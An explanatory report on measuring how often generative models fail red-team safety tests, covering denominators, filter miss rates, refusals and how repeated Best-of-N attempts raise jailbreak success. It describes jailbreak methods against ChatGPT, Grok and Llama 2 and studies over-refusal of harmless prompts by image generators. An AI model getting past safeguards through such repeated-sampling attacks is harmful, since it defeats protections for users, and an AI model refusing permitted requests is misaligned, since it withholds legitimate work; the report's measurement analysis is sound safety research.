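# Reporting how often generative models fail safety tests, and what the rates mean at scale

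## What a failure rate is and how a red-team test produces one

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI model produce outputs it should not. Companies that build generative models (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) do it before release and often afterwards, and so do security firms, academics and government institutes. Testers who run enough attempts can report the result as a failure rate, which is the number of harmful outputs, or of successful attacks, divided by a stated number of trials. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the safety-testing documents they release alongside a new model.

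A typical figure comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers the image generator inside ChatGPT. Testers wrote 3,112 adversarial prompts, which are requests meant to draw out a forbidden image. Of these, 3,085 (99.1%) led to a safe output. The other 27 led to images that broke OpenAI's policies and that its filters would have let through.

The 99.1% figure applies to prompts that OpenAI wrote to cause trouble, so it is not the share of ordinary users' images that are safe. It also doesn't measure what happens when someone whose prompt fails tries again twenty times, or how the product handles tricks the testers never thought of. The grading might be wrong, and it isn't clear whether 99.1% is a good score, since a rival with 98% may have faced harder prompts. To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know something about how testers produce it.

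### From a list of harms to a percentage

Take an invented test of an image generator, with 1,000 prompts and 10 failures.

The testers begin by choosing which harms to look for. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, gives the example of a social media platform adding a chatbot that it expects many children to use. The platform might test only for pornographic content, after studying past incidents and talking to groups who know how children come across such material. The law also limits the choice. In the UK, a firm cannot directly test whether its generator will produce child sexual abuse material, because making or possessing it is a crime. Suppose the testers here choose sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) and graphic violence, and write down what counts as each.

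Then they write prompts, by hand or with a language model that generates variations. Ofcom separates prompts that imitate ordinary use, where an innocent request might go wrong by accident, from prompts that imitate deliberate misuse or probe the filters with misspellings and coded words. A tester who fills half the list with innocent requests will very probably report a lower failure rate for the same product than one who includes none. In the invented test, all 1,000 prompts imitate misuse.

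Each prompt now goes through the safety stack, which is the set of refusals, prompt filters and output filters between a request and what the user sees. In the stack OpenAI describes, classifiers (programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden) check the request before it reaches the image generator. A separate monitoring model then inspects all the text and images that go into the generator, as well as the finished image before the user sees it. Suppose the prompt filters in the invented test stop 500 requests. The generator makes images for the other 500, and 430 of those are harmless, perhaps because the model drew something milder than the prompt called for. The output filter blocks 60 of the 70 harmful images, and the other 10 get through.

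The person or model that decides those 70 images are harmful is called the grader. OpenAI used an automated grader that judged each image ten times, and went by the consensus. The failure rate includes any mistakes the grader makes.

Ten failures divided by 1,000 prompts is a failure rate of 1%, which a developer could also report as 99% safe outputs. Dividing the same ten failures by the 70 harmful images gives 14%, which is the failure rate of the filters alone. Many testers would call the 1% an attack success rate, but a report that uses this term has to define it. Ofcom defines it as the proportion of all prompts that produce the specified harm, while other researchers use it for the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves when allowed many attempts at each.

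The 99% also combines 430 prompts for which the user got a harmless picture with 560 for which a filter stepped in and the user got nothing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports these outcomes separately for a later version of the generator. With one of the two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of adversarial prompts ended in a safe image, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in an unsafe image that the user would have seen. For sexual prompts, the figures were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%. Nearly all the protection against sexual images came from blocking, so a weakness in the filters would matter much more there than for political images, where 90.4% of prompts produced a safe picture.

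None of these percentages measures prevalence, which is the share of real-world outputs, conversations, users or views that involve the harm. Prevalence depends on what people ask for. Suppose that one request in 10,000 in ordinary traffic resembles the prompts in the invented test, and that the safety stack handles those requests as it did in the test. These requests would then lead to a user seeing a harmful image about once in every million requests overall, and innocent requests that go wrong by accident would add an unknown amount. The one-in-10,000 figure is assumed, because the test cannot measure it. OpenAI warned in the Images 2.0 card that its numbers do not represent how often such prompts occur in real traffic, and repeated the warning for Images 2.5.

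If a model fails a red-team test 1% of the time, harm in ordinary use is probably much rarer than that, but a determined person with a better prompt than any on the testers' list may still succeed far more often.

### Showing that a failure can happen, and measuring how often it does

A lot of red teaming produces no rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe one common use of it as a kind of "existence proof", in which testers find an example of bad behaviour, which shows that the behaviour is possible, but don't try to quantify it.

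The British security firm Mindgard supplied two such proofs in 2026. It got ChatGPT to make violent and sexualised images by slightly altering a widely shared joke prompt, according to a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI added safeguards against the prompt, and Mindgard reported that small further changes got around them. Both results were useful to OpenAI, which learned of a weakness and then learned that its first fix had not removed it. But nobody can work out how often the prompt works from a collection of successes, because it doesn't include the total number of attempts.

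The other case, in Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), shows why the difference matters. Mindgard demonstrated a prompt that drew prohibited images from Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, because if a prompt works once in every 20 tries on average, someone who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing only refusals. To find out whether the real rate is one in 20 or one in 2,000, someone has to send the prompt many times and count the refusals as well as the successes.

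Red teaming began mostly as a way to show that a failure could happen, rather than to measure how often it did. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which the company set up in 2018 and which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. The paper stresses that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark puts the same fixed set of prompts to every model, which makes comparison easy but covers only harms that somebody has already defined. Microsoft's team prefers to start from the damage a particular product could do in its setting and work backwards to a way of causing it. In one operation, the team jailbroke a language model (got it to go along with something its safety training should have made it refuse) and connected it to speech software to see whether it could run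 a scam by voice. The operation produced a proof of concept but no failure rate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a team that has found a successful prompt may not know how likely it is to succeed again. The team also learns little about why the prompt worked or which others would. The researchers see automated testing at scale as a way to estimate likelihood. In a small test of their own, they gave an image generator prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", without specifying gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of everyone in the pictures by hand. This test involved no attack and measured how a product behaves when ordinary users make ordinary requests.

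Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had reached a similar view from outside the industry. They examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly by the developers of models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises differed in their goals, their testers and the access those testers had, and there was no standard for reporting the results. They concluded that red teaming was "much more qualitative, subjective and exploratory" than outsiders might realise. They still saw value in it, because in all six cases it found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

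But it makes the results a poor basis for a rate. In one exercise, Anthropic hired crowdworkers and later published the 38,961 attacks they made. The percentage of successful attacks in that dataset would depend heavily on what the workers chose to attack. They had limited time per task, and Feffer and colleagues note that some kept returning to the same kinds of harm because harmful outputs were easy to get there.

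OpenAI tested its image generator differently, by running a fixed list of prompts through the filters and an automated grader. This is close to what Microsoft's team would call benchmarking, whatever OpenAI calls it. It produces a number that someone else could, in principle, check, but the drawback is that people will compare that number with others.

### When one rate can be compared with another

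Suppose a research team invents a jailbreak that succeeds 65% of the time, against 40% for an older one. To explain what it would take to call the new one better, Chouldechova and colleagues use the example of a clinical trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. These percentages accurately describe the patients in the trial. Doctors want to know about other patients, so they treat the percentages as evidence about a wider population. To call the new treatment superior, they must also judge that three-year survival is the right outcome to care about, given side effects and cost.

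Statisticians have a pair of words for the gap between the patients in the trial and the patients in the world. The estimate is the number that comes out of the study. The estimand is the true quantity that the researchers want the estimate to capture. In the invented test the estimate is 1%. The estimand might be the probability that a prompt of this kind, sent to this product with these settings, produces an image that really does violate the policy. In lightly simplified notation,

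α = Pr[ s(L(x)) = 1 ]

where x is a prompt drawn at random from the whole range of prompts the testers care about, L(x) is what the system returns, and s is a perfect judge who answers 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. No tester has access to s or to the whole range. They have n actual prompts and an actual grader J, and so they compute

failure rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(xᵢ))

and hope that it lands near α. In the authors' view, a comparison of two rates is really a comparison of two αs, with the rates as evidence. They set out two conditions which, if both hold, make the comparison meaningful.

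One is conceptual coherence, which means the two estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare. If the researchers in the trial had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, nobody would have accepted the result, however many patients they enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues show that AI researchers make this kind of comparison. One published study compared a jailbreak that had 392 chances to succeed on each request with another that had a single chance.

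The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must properly measure its estimand. Poorly chosen prompts can violate this condition. A re-examination of a large jailbreak study found that its 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request would not violate any provider's policy on any sensible reading, yet the study would count an answer as a successful attack. According to the same re-examination, complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts on political activities. Adding more prompts like these would make the estimate more precise, but it would still measure the wrong thing. Even with perfect prompts, a grader that makes more mistakes on one system's outputs than on another's will distort the comparison.

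Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that the estimand is worth measuring. The paper's example is a test that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Testers could measure how often that happens almost without error, and could compare models on it.

Few readers of a system card will have what they need to apply this standard in full, but they can check whether the same people ran the same prompts on both products. OpenAI's two cards show why this matters. For the later card, OpenAI ran both models on the newer test, and GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst had a failure rate of 1.09%, against 1.64% for Images 2.0, though the difference was too small to be statistically significant. In the April card, the rate for Images 2.0 was 27 in 3,112, or 0.87%, so a reader who compared that figure with the newer model's 1.09% could easily conclude that the newer model lets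 more harmful images through. OpenAI does not explain why the rate for Images 2.0 nearly doubled between the two tests, but harder prompts or a stricter grader could account for it.

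## What the failures are divided by

The 0.87% failure rate for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is the 27 missed images divided by all 3,112 images the generator made. Dividing by only the 685 images that broke OpenAI's policy gives 3.9%. Both percentages summarize the test accurately, but the second is four and a half times the first.

OpenAI ran the test in two modes. In thinking mode, the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws, while standard mode skips this step.

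| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images that every filter missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |
| Missed images as a share of violating images | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The fourth row is the end-to-end failure rate, or how often the whole system, model and filters together, would have let a forbidden image reach the user. It is almost the same in both modes. The last row is the miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that the filters fail to catch. It is three times as high in thinking mode.

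The two rates are linked by a multiplication:

end-to-end failure rate = share of images that violate policy × miss rate

The rate of violating images that get past the filters is 22.0% × 3.94% ≈ 0.87% in standard mode and 6.68% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84% in thinking mode. The model made violating images about a third as often in thinking mode, but the filters missed about three times as large a share of them, so the two rates are nearly equal.

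OpenAI attributes the first change to having trained the thinking model to turn an adversarial request into a safe picture instead of drawing what the prompt asks for. It doesn't explain the second, but it's plausible that the miss rate rose without the filters getting worse. In the invented test from the previous section, the generator made 70 harmful images and the filters missed 10, or 14%. Suppose that 50 of the 70 were blatant and the filters caught them all, while the other 20 were subtle and the filters caught only half. If a new model avoids the blatant images but still draws the subtle ones, the filters miss the same 10 images out of 20 instead of 70. The miss rate rises to 50%, although the same 10 harmful images reach users as before.

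It's also possible that the filters do work less well on images from thinking mode. OpenAI could test this by taking the prompts that led to a violating image in both modes and checking whether the filters caught fewer of the images from thinking mode. The published totals don't allow that comparison.

The end-to-end rate shows how well the product withstood these prompts. The miss rate matters more to the people who maintain the filters, and to anyone worried that the model's own refusals might fail. If a trick made the thinking model draw whatever it was asked for, the filters would be the only protection left. A miss rate of 12.5% would then let through one in eight violating images, although the filters might do better if most of the new images were blatant.

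Readers can easily mistake a miss rate for an end-to-end rate when a developer reports it as a percentage of successes. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video generator, lists figures between 95.1% and 99.7% under the heading "not_unsafe". To get them, OpenAI generated videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model and measured how much of the unsafe content the safety stack blocked. The 95.1%, for violence and gore, is comparable to the share of violating images that the Images 2.0 filters caught, which was 96.1% in standard mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. Comparing it with the 99.1% for Images 2.0 instead makes it look misleadingly poor.

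### What each filter caught

In standard mode, the image filter, which checks the finished picture, caught 598 of the 685 violating images (87.3%), and the prompt filter caught 529 (77.2%). Adding these percentages doesn't give a combined catch rate, because they total 164.5%.

The sum goes wrong because OpenAI checked each filter separately against all 685 images, asking whether it would have caught the image or the request behind it, whatever the other filter did. Most images failed both checks. Subtraction gives the overlap:

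- Both filters caught 469 images.
- Only the image filter caught 129.
- Only the prompt filter caught 60.
- Neither caught the remaining 27.

In thinking mode, the image filter caught 357 of the 464 violating images and the prompt filter caught 222. Both filters caught 173 of the same images, so together they caught 406 and missed 58.

The prompt filter's 77.2% is therefore a poor measure of what the product would lose without it. If the prompt filter were removed, the image filter would still catch most of the same images. Misses would rise from 27 to 87, and the end-to-end failure rate from 0.87% to 2.8%. Removing the image filter instead would let 156 images through, or 5.0%.

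Multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how many violating images got past both filters. The image filter missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were independent, both would have missed 2.9%, or about 20 images, but both missed 27. Images that got past one filter were somewhat more likely to get past the other, perhaps because both filters had trouble detecting the same subtle violations.

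The image filter's catch rate in the live product would have yet another denominator, because the prompt filter stops some requests before they become images. Of the 156 violating images in the test whose prompts would have passed the prompt filter, the image filter caught 129, or 82.7%. An engineer reading the live product's logs could wrongly conclude from this lower rate that the image filter had deteriorated since the test.

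### Prompts, images, conversations, users and views

In standard mode each prompt produced one image, so 0.87% is both a rate per prompt and a rate per image. The thinking-mode rate can only be per image, or per attempt at generating one. Because the first run produced so few violating images, OpenAI ran the same prompts again, which adds less information than new prompts would. But 6,944 is not a multiple of the 3,112 prompts, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it got that number. Part of the reason might be that thinking mode can produce a series of up to eight images at once, as heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* describes. If the 58 missed images came from 58 different prompts, 1.9% of the prompts led to a failure at least once. The share is lower if some prompts failed repeatedly, but a reader can't tell whether any did.

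Outside a test, there are more units to choose from. Suppose 1,000 people use an image generator in one day. Each person has five conversations of four prompts, and each prompt returns two images. Twenty of the images are harmful, and they come from 12 prompts in eight conversations by five users. The day's images get a million views in total. Harmful images account for 30,000 of those views because one of them spread widely on social media.

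| Unit | Harmful | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 20 | 40,000 | 0.05% |
| Prompt | 12 | 20,000 | 0.06% |
| Conversation | 8 | 5,000 | 0.16% |
| User | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| View | 30,000 | 1,000,000 | 3% |

The highest rate is 60 times the lowest, although the product and its users are the same in every row. A company that wanted to reassure people would pick the lowest rate, while a campaigner might prefer the highest.

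The rate per image is the natural one for judging a generator, because a generator makes images. The rate per user indicates how widespread the problem is, but it depends on how long the company counts for, because more users will have had at least one harmful image after a month than after a day. For a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, it matters a great deal whether three people saw it or 30,000, and only the rate per view reflects that.

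The choice of unit is also a problem for text. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model from 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases (1.2% of prompts) in which the grader judged a response more harmful than a stock refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful.

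If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, there were between four and 20 harmful responses, so the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses went wrong in one of the four cases, which narrows the range only slightly. Kaur thinks the missing rate per response is the one that matters for a claim about deployment, because users receive responses. That seems right for someone who asks once, but for someone prepared to ask five times, the rate per prompt would be closer to the chance of getting a harmful response. Readers could have calculated both rates if Anthropic had also published the number of harmful responses.

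With human attackers, even the prompt may be too small a unit. Suppose an expert sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one based on the last reply, and only the hundredth works. Kaur argues that this is one trial rather than 100, because the prompts depend on each other, and that repeating the trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. On that view, a 1% failure rate would be badly misleading, because the expert's only trial succeeded.

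Readers often can't tell which unit an attack success rate is calculated over. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the term ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code.

### Refusals, errors and harmless substitutes

Some prompts produce nothing to grade. The product may refuse, return an error or draw a harmless picture instead of the one the tester wanted. The failure rate depends on how the tester counts these cases.

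Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, sent up to 1,785 plainly harmful prompts to several image generators. They counted provider error messages and completely black images as refusals. A response was safe if it was a refusal or an image that at least two of three AI graders rated harmless. By this measure, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, accessed through ChatGPT, gave a harmful image for 17.5% of the prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which anyone can download, did so for 80.5%.

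Dividing by the number of images delivered leaves little difference between the two systems. DALL-E 3 refused 76.3% of the prompts, so the 17.5% that produced harmful images make up about 74% of the images it delivered. Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocked only 3.0%, and about 83% of its delivered images were harmful. This is the wrong denominator for comparing how well the two systems protect users, because it ignores DALL-E 3's refusals.

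The problem is smaller when refusals are rare. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tests generators on images that could serve a harmful purpose without looking shocking. It calculates the refusal rate over all prompts and the other scores only over the images the models returned. Since the eleven models refused an average of 2.45% of requests, the two denominators are nearly equal.

Errors are harder to classify, because a message that no image is available might come from a safety filter or from an overloaded server. If 200 of the 1,000 prompts in the invented test time out, the ten failures are 1% of all prompts but 1.25% of those that got an answer. Counting the timeouts as safe would make an unreliable product look safer than a reliable one. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a study of four image-editing systems, reran requests three times if they had hit temporary errors. This cleared all the technical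 errors for the systems from Google and OpenAI. Alibaba's system kept returning an error for some requests, and the researchers counted these as blocks, although they couldn't see the cause. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of the filters around language models, counts every empty response as a refusal, which includes filtering by the provider but could also include ordinary faults.

It also matters which part of the product refused. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates refusals in which the system blocks the request from those in which the model declines in words. In its tests, GPT-5 gave non-harmful responses more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of those responses were refusals rather than harmless output.

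OpenAI counts harmless substitutes as safe in both of its image cards. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure harm, but the substitutes shouldn't all be credited to safety work. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has no built-in safety training, according to Cheng and colleagues, yet it answered around 16% of the harmful prompts with a harmless image that its checker let through. Some of the prompts were probably too vague or described things the model couldn't draw. If so, a more capable generator could have a higher failure rate with the same safeguards.

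Blocked prompts cause a related problem in the later card, for Images 2.5. OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked if its moderation stopped the prompt and no image was shown, so the blocks may include prompts that would have produced a harmless picture. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 1.09% of prompts ended in an unsafe image, and 22.99% ended in either an unsafe image or a block. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 4.7%, which is not directly comparable to the earlier 3.9% miss rate because the 22.99% may include those harmless cases. The earlier test avoided this problem by generating an image first and then checking whether the filters would have stopped it.

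### Harmless requests that the filters block

A filter that blocked every request would have a failure rate of zero on any red-team test. To detect this, testers also need to measure the share of harmless prompts that the product refuses. They must keep these prompts separate from the red-team set, because mixing them in would lower the failure rate.

Cheng and colleagues built such a set from 1,800 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game *Minecraft*. DALL-E 3 refused 51.7% of these through ChatGPT but only 18.5% through the API, OpenAI's interface for software developers. Stable Diffusion refused 2.0%. Across generators and types of harm, safer responses to harmful prompts tended to go with more refusals of harmless ones. The researchers had kept prompts that another model often refused, so the 51.7%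 doesn't measure how often ChatGPT refused ordinary requests.

Some refusals seem to have depended more on a prompt's wording than on its meaning. For prompts about illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless ones and 67% of the harmful ones. If the test had included only harmful prompts, the 67% would have counted as a success.

Language models show the same tension. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of the harmless prompts. Developers can make this trade-off deliberately. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened the "safety margin" of its classifiers, the band of harmless or low-risk requests that they block as a precaution, and acknowledged that this blocks more harmless prompts.

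Some developers report the two rates side by side. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* has separate tests for requests that violate its policy and for benign ones. OpenAI did the same for Sora 2, and the results differ by subject. On self-harm, the filters missed 0.3% of unsafe content and wrongly blocked 5.4% of harmless content. On extremism and hate, they missed 3.2% and wrongly blocked 0.9%. A single accuracy score would not show that the filters were stricter on self-harm than on extremism and hate.

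Wrongly blocked requests can also be counted as a share of either all harmless requests or all blocked requests. If 100 of a million requests are adversarial, as in the earlier assumption of one in 10,000, a filter that stops all 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 9,999 harmless requests. A person with a harmless request then has a 1% chance of being blocked, but 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. The company should know the second figure before it suspends the accounts of people whose requests were blocked.

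## One attempt or many

The invented test ran each of its 1,000 prompts once. Real users can repeat a prompt, and the same prompt can produce a different image each time, so a prompt that yields nothing harmful at first may produce a harmful image on the fiftieth try.

Suppose a single attempt has probability p of producing a harmful output. It produces none with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next, the probability that k attempts all produce nothing harmful is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case there is at least one harmful output, so

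chance of at least one harmful output in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts (k) | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt is ten times less likely to work, an attacker needs about ten times as many. An even chance of at least one success takes 69 attempts at a 1% success rate per attempt, and 693 at 0.1%. The extra attempts matter a lot to someone typing by hand but very little to someone running a script.

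The per-attempt rate is the probability that one request produces a harmful output. The per-goal rate is the share of harmful goals that an attacker reaches at least once within a stated number of attempts. A goal is whatever the attacker wants, such as a sexual image of a particular person. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, "attack success rate" usually means the per-goal rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual calculation for n goals and up to K attempts at each roughly as

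per-goal rate = (1/n) × Σ (1 if any attempt at goal i succeeded, otherwise 0)

Studies of image generators use both kinds of rate. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) made ten images for each prompt and scored the prompt by the proportion that were unsafe. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also used ten images per prompt, but one of its measures counts a prompt as unsafe if any of the ten images is. A prompt with one unsafe image in ten scores 10% by the proportion and 100% by the any-image rule.

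*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter rule, counting a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. This measures how reliable an attack is. An attack that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 12.5% chance of succeeding all three times.

### Why the average rate is not enough

It's tempting to take a published per-attempt rate, put it into the formula and read off the risk from a persistent attacker. This works only if every prompt has the same chance of success. Here are three imaginary products with a per-attempt rate of 1%:

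| How the 1% is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One prompt in ten works 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One prompt in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, trying again doesn't help an attacker, because each prompt either works the first time or never works. For a given average, the per-goal rate is highest when every prompt has the same risk. So if the attempts are independent, applying the formula to the average rate gives an upper limit. The average alone isn't much help. If it is 1%, 100 attempts at each prompt could succeed on anywhere from 1% to 63% of the prompts.

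Running each prompt once can't narrow this range, because it shows only whether the prompt produced a harmful image that time. Running the ten prompts that produced harmful images in the invented test once more would help. If those prompts always produce harmful images, all ten will do so again. If every prompt in the test produces one 1% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten will.

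Running each prompt a few times may not be enough to find the ones that only occasionally cause failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each prompt three times and, for several language models, found no failures on a large majority of prompts. But a prompt that causes a failure 1% of the time has a 97% chance of causing none in three runs.

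### 392 attempts against one

In the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Their new method succeeded on 89% of the prompts and an older one on 31%.

The new method varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues used 49 settings and took eight responses under each, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model then selected the most promising response for the grader. The older method refined an attack on each prompt over 500 steps, then produced only one response.

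A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The new method could therefore have reached 89% even if each of its attempts was much less likely to succeed than the older method's single one. Chouldechova and colleagues claim only that these numbers can't show which method is better, not that the older one is. They suggest that a fairer test would also give the older method 392 attempts, using the versions of the attack that it produced along the way.

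They also reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The per-attempt rate stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts that worked at least once rose as the settings became more random. Extra randomness made many prompts less likely to work but raised others from practically zero to slightly above it. Over 49 attempts, a prompt that goes from 0% to 2% gains a 63% chance of working at least once, while one that drops from 90% to 60% is still almost certain to.

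This suggests an awkward baseline for any new jailbreak, which is to send the plain request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with the 160 prompts from the large jailbreak study they had re-examined. That study reported that 31% of the plain prompts worked on Llama 2 7B Chat with one response each. When Chouldechova and colleagues took 50 responses to each prompt at a very random setting, 83% of the prompts worked at least once. The best of the study's 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

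The 83% and 88% come from different graders, so the gap between them means little. Many of the prompts weren't really harmful, which inflates both figures. Llama 2 is an old model, so neither this result nor the comparison of 89% with 31% shows how safe current products are. Both results do show how much of a high attack success rate can come from the number of attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at the default setting of a popular program for running models. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response each, none worked. With 100 responses each, half of the requests worked at least once according to the strictest of three automated graders, and all of them did according to the most lenient. From their own informal reading of the responses, the researchers estimated that about 42% of the requests worked at least once.

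The graders disagreed so much partly because repeated attempts also give a grader more chances to be wrong. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, then by the same formula it will report at least one false success for 63% of goals that each get 100 harmless responses. A grader that is accurate enough for single responses may be useless for judging whether any of 100 attempts succeeded.

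### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing every goal thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to predict the per-goal rate from a smaller test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how the chance of success varies between goals. In Best-of-N sampling, the attacker makes N attempts and needs only one to succeed.

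Call the chance that one attempt at a particular goal succeeds θ (theta). Each goal has its own θ, and the model assumes that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape:

density of goals at θ ∝ θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

The per-attempt rate is the average of θ, which equals α/(α + β). For a given β, a smaller α means more goals have a θ near zero, where attacks almost never work.

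A goal with success chance θ is still unreached after N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

share of goals not yet reached ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β but not on N. (It equals Γ(α+β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that aren't whole.) Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unreached share by 10^(−α). If α is 1, that leaves a tenth of it. If α is 0.16, it leaves 69%. A larger α therefore means faster progress for the attacker, although one passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.

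For any single goal, the chance of remaining unreached shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than the formula's N^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) had explained the difference using earlier jailbreaking data. Easy goals are reached within a few attempts, and the remaining goals have tiny success rates, so the average falls slowly. The exception in the data was a small Llama 3 model, on which every prompt worked within the number of attempts allowed and the unreached share fell faster than a power law predicts.

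Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, state more generally that the slow decline requires some prompts to have success rates arbitrarily close to zero. If every prompt succeeds at least 1% of the time, the share that has not succeeded after N attempts is at most 0.99^N, which is under 0.01% after 1,000 attempts.

The model also explains how one attack can overtake another as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues tried two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. For the first, the fitted values were α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, which imply a per-attempt success rate of about 27%. For the second, they were 0.37 and 2.14, which imply about 15%. But the second method was ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had reached 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the first. A tester who made only one attempt per goal would have wrongly judged the first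 method more dangerous.

The researchers predict the rate for more attempts by estimating α from a small test and extending the curve from the last measured point. If an attack reaches 70% of its goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.37, 1,000 attempts should reduce the remaining 30% to about 13%, for a per-goal rate of about 87%.

The method was tested on 159 harmful requests, across 12 combinations of three kinds of attack, two language models and two graders. Each request was attempted 10,000 times to establish the true rates, and the method then had to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts from only 100. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which put each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k, where k is the number of attempts, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method does badly because it gives any request with no successes in the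 first 100 attempts a zero chance of success at any number of attempts. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the new one predicted 89.4%.

That is a good result for a tenfold extrapolation, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The attempts at a goal are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this assumption. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, exclude such attackers from a similar method of their own.
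- No goal is impossible. Under a Beta distribution, every goal falls eventually. If a filter reliably blocks 20% of the goals, the true rate can never pass 80%, and Feng and colleagues give a modified formula for this case.
- The success rates really do follow a Beta distribution. In the researchers' own checks, the fit passed in nine of the 12 combinations. It failed on the data in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), where some prompts worked nearly every time and many others rarely or never did.

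The values of α and β also belong to one combination of prompts, attack, model and grader, so they do not transfer to another product. Feng and colleagues add that the remaining errors are more often underestimates of the risk than overestimates. Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on up to 1,000 attempts, and warn that large developers need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts. Both methods concern repeated attempts at the same goals, and forecasting across many different prompts is a separate problem.

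### Which rate to use

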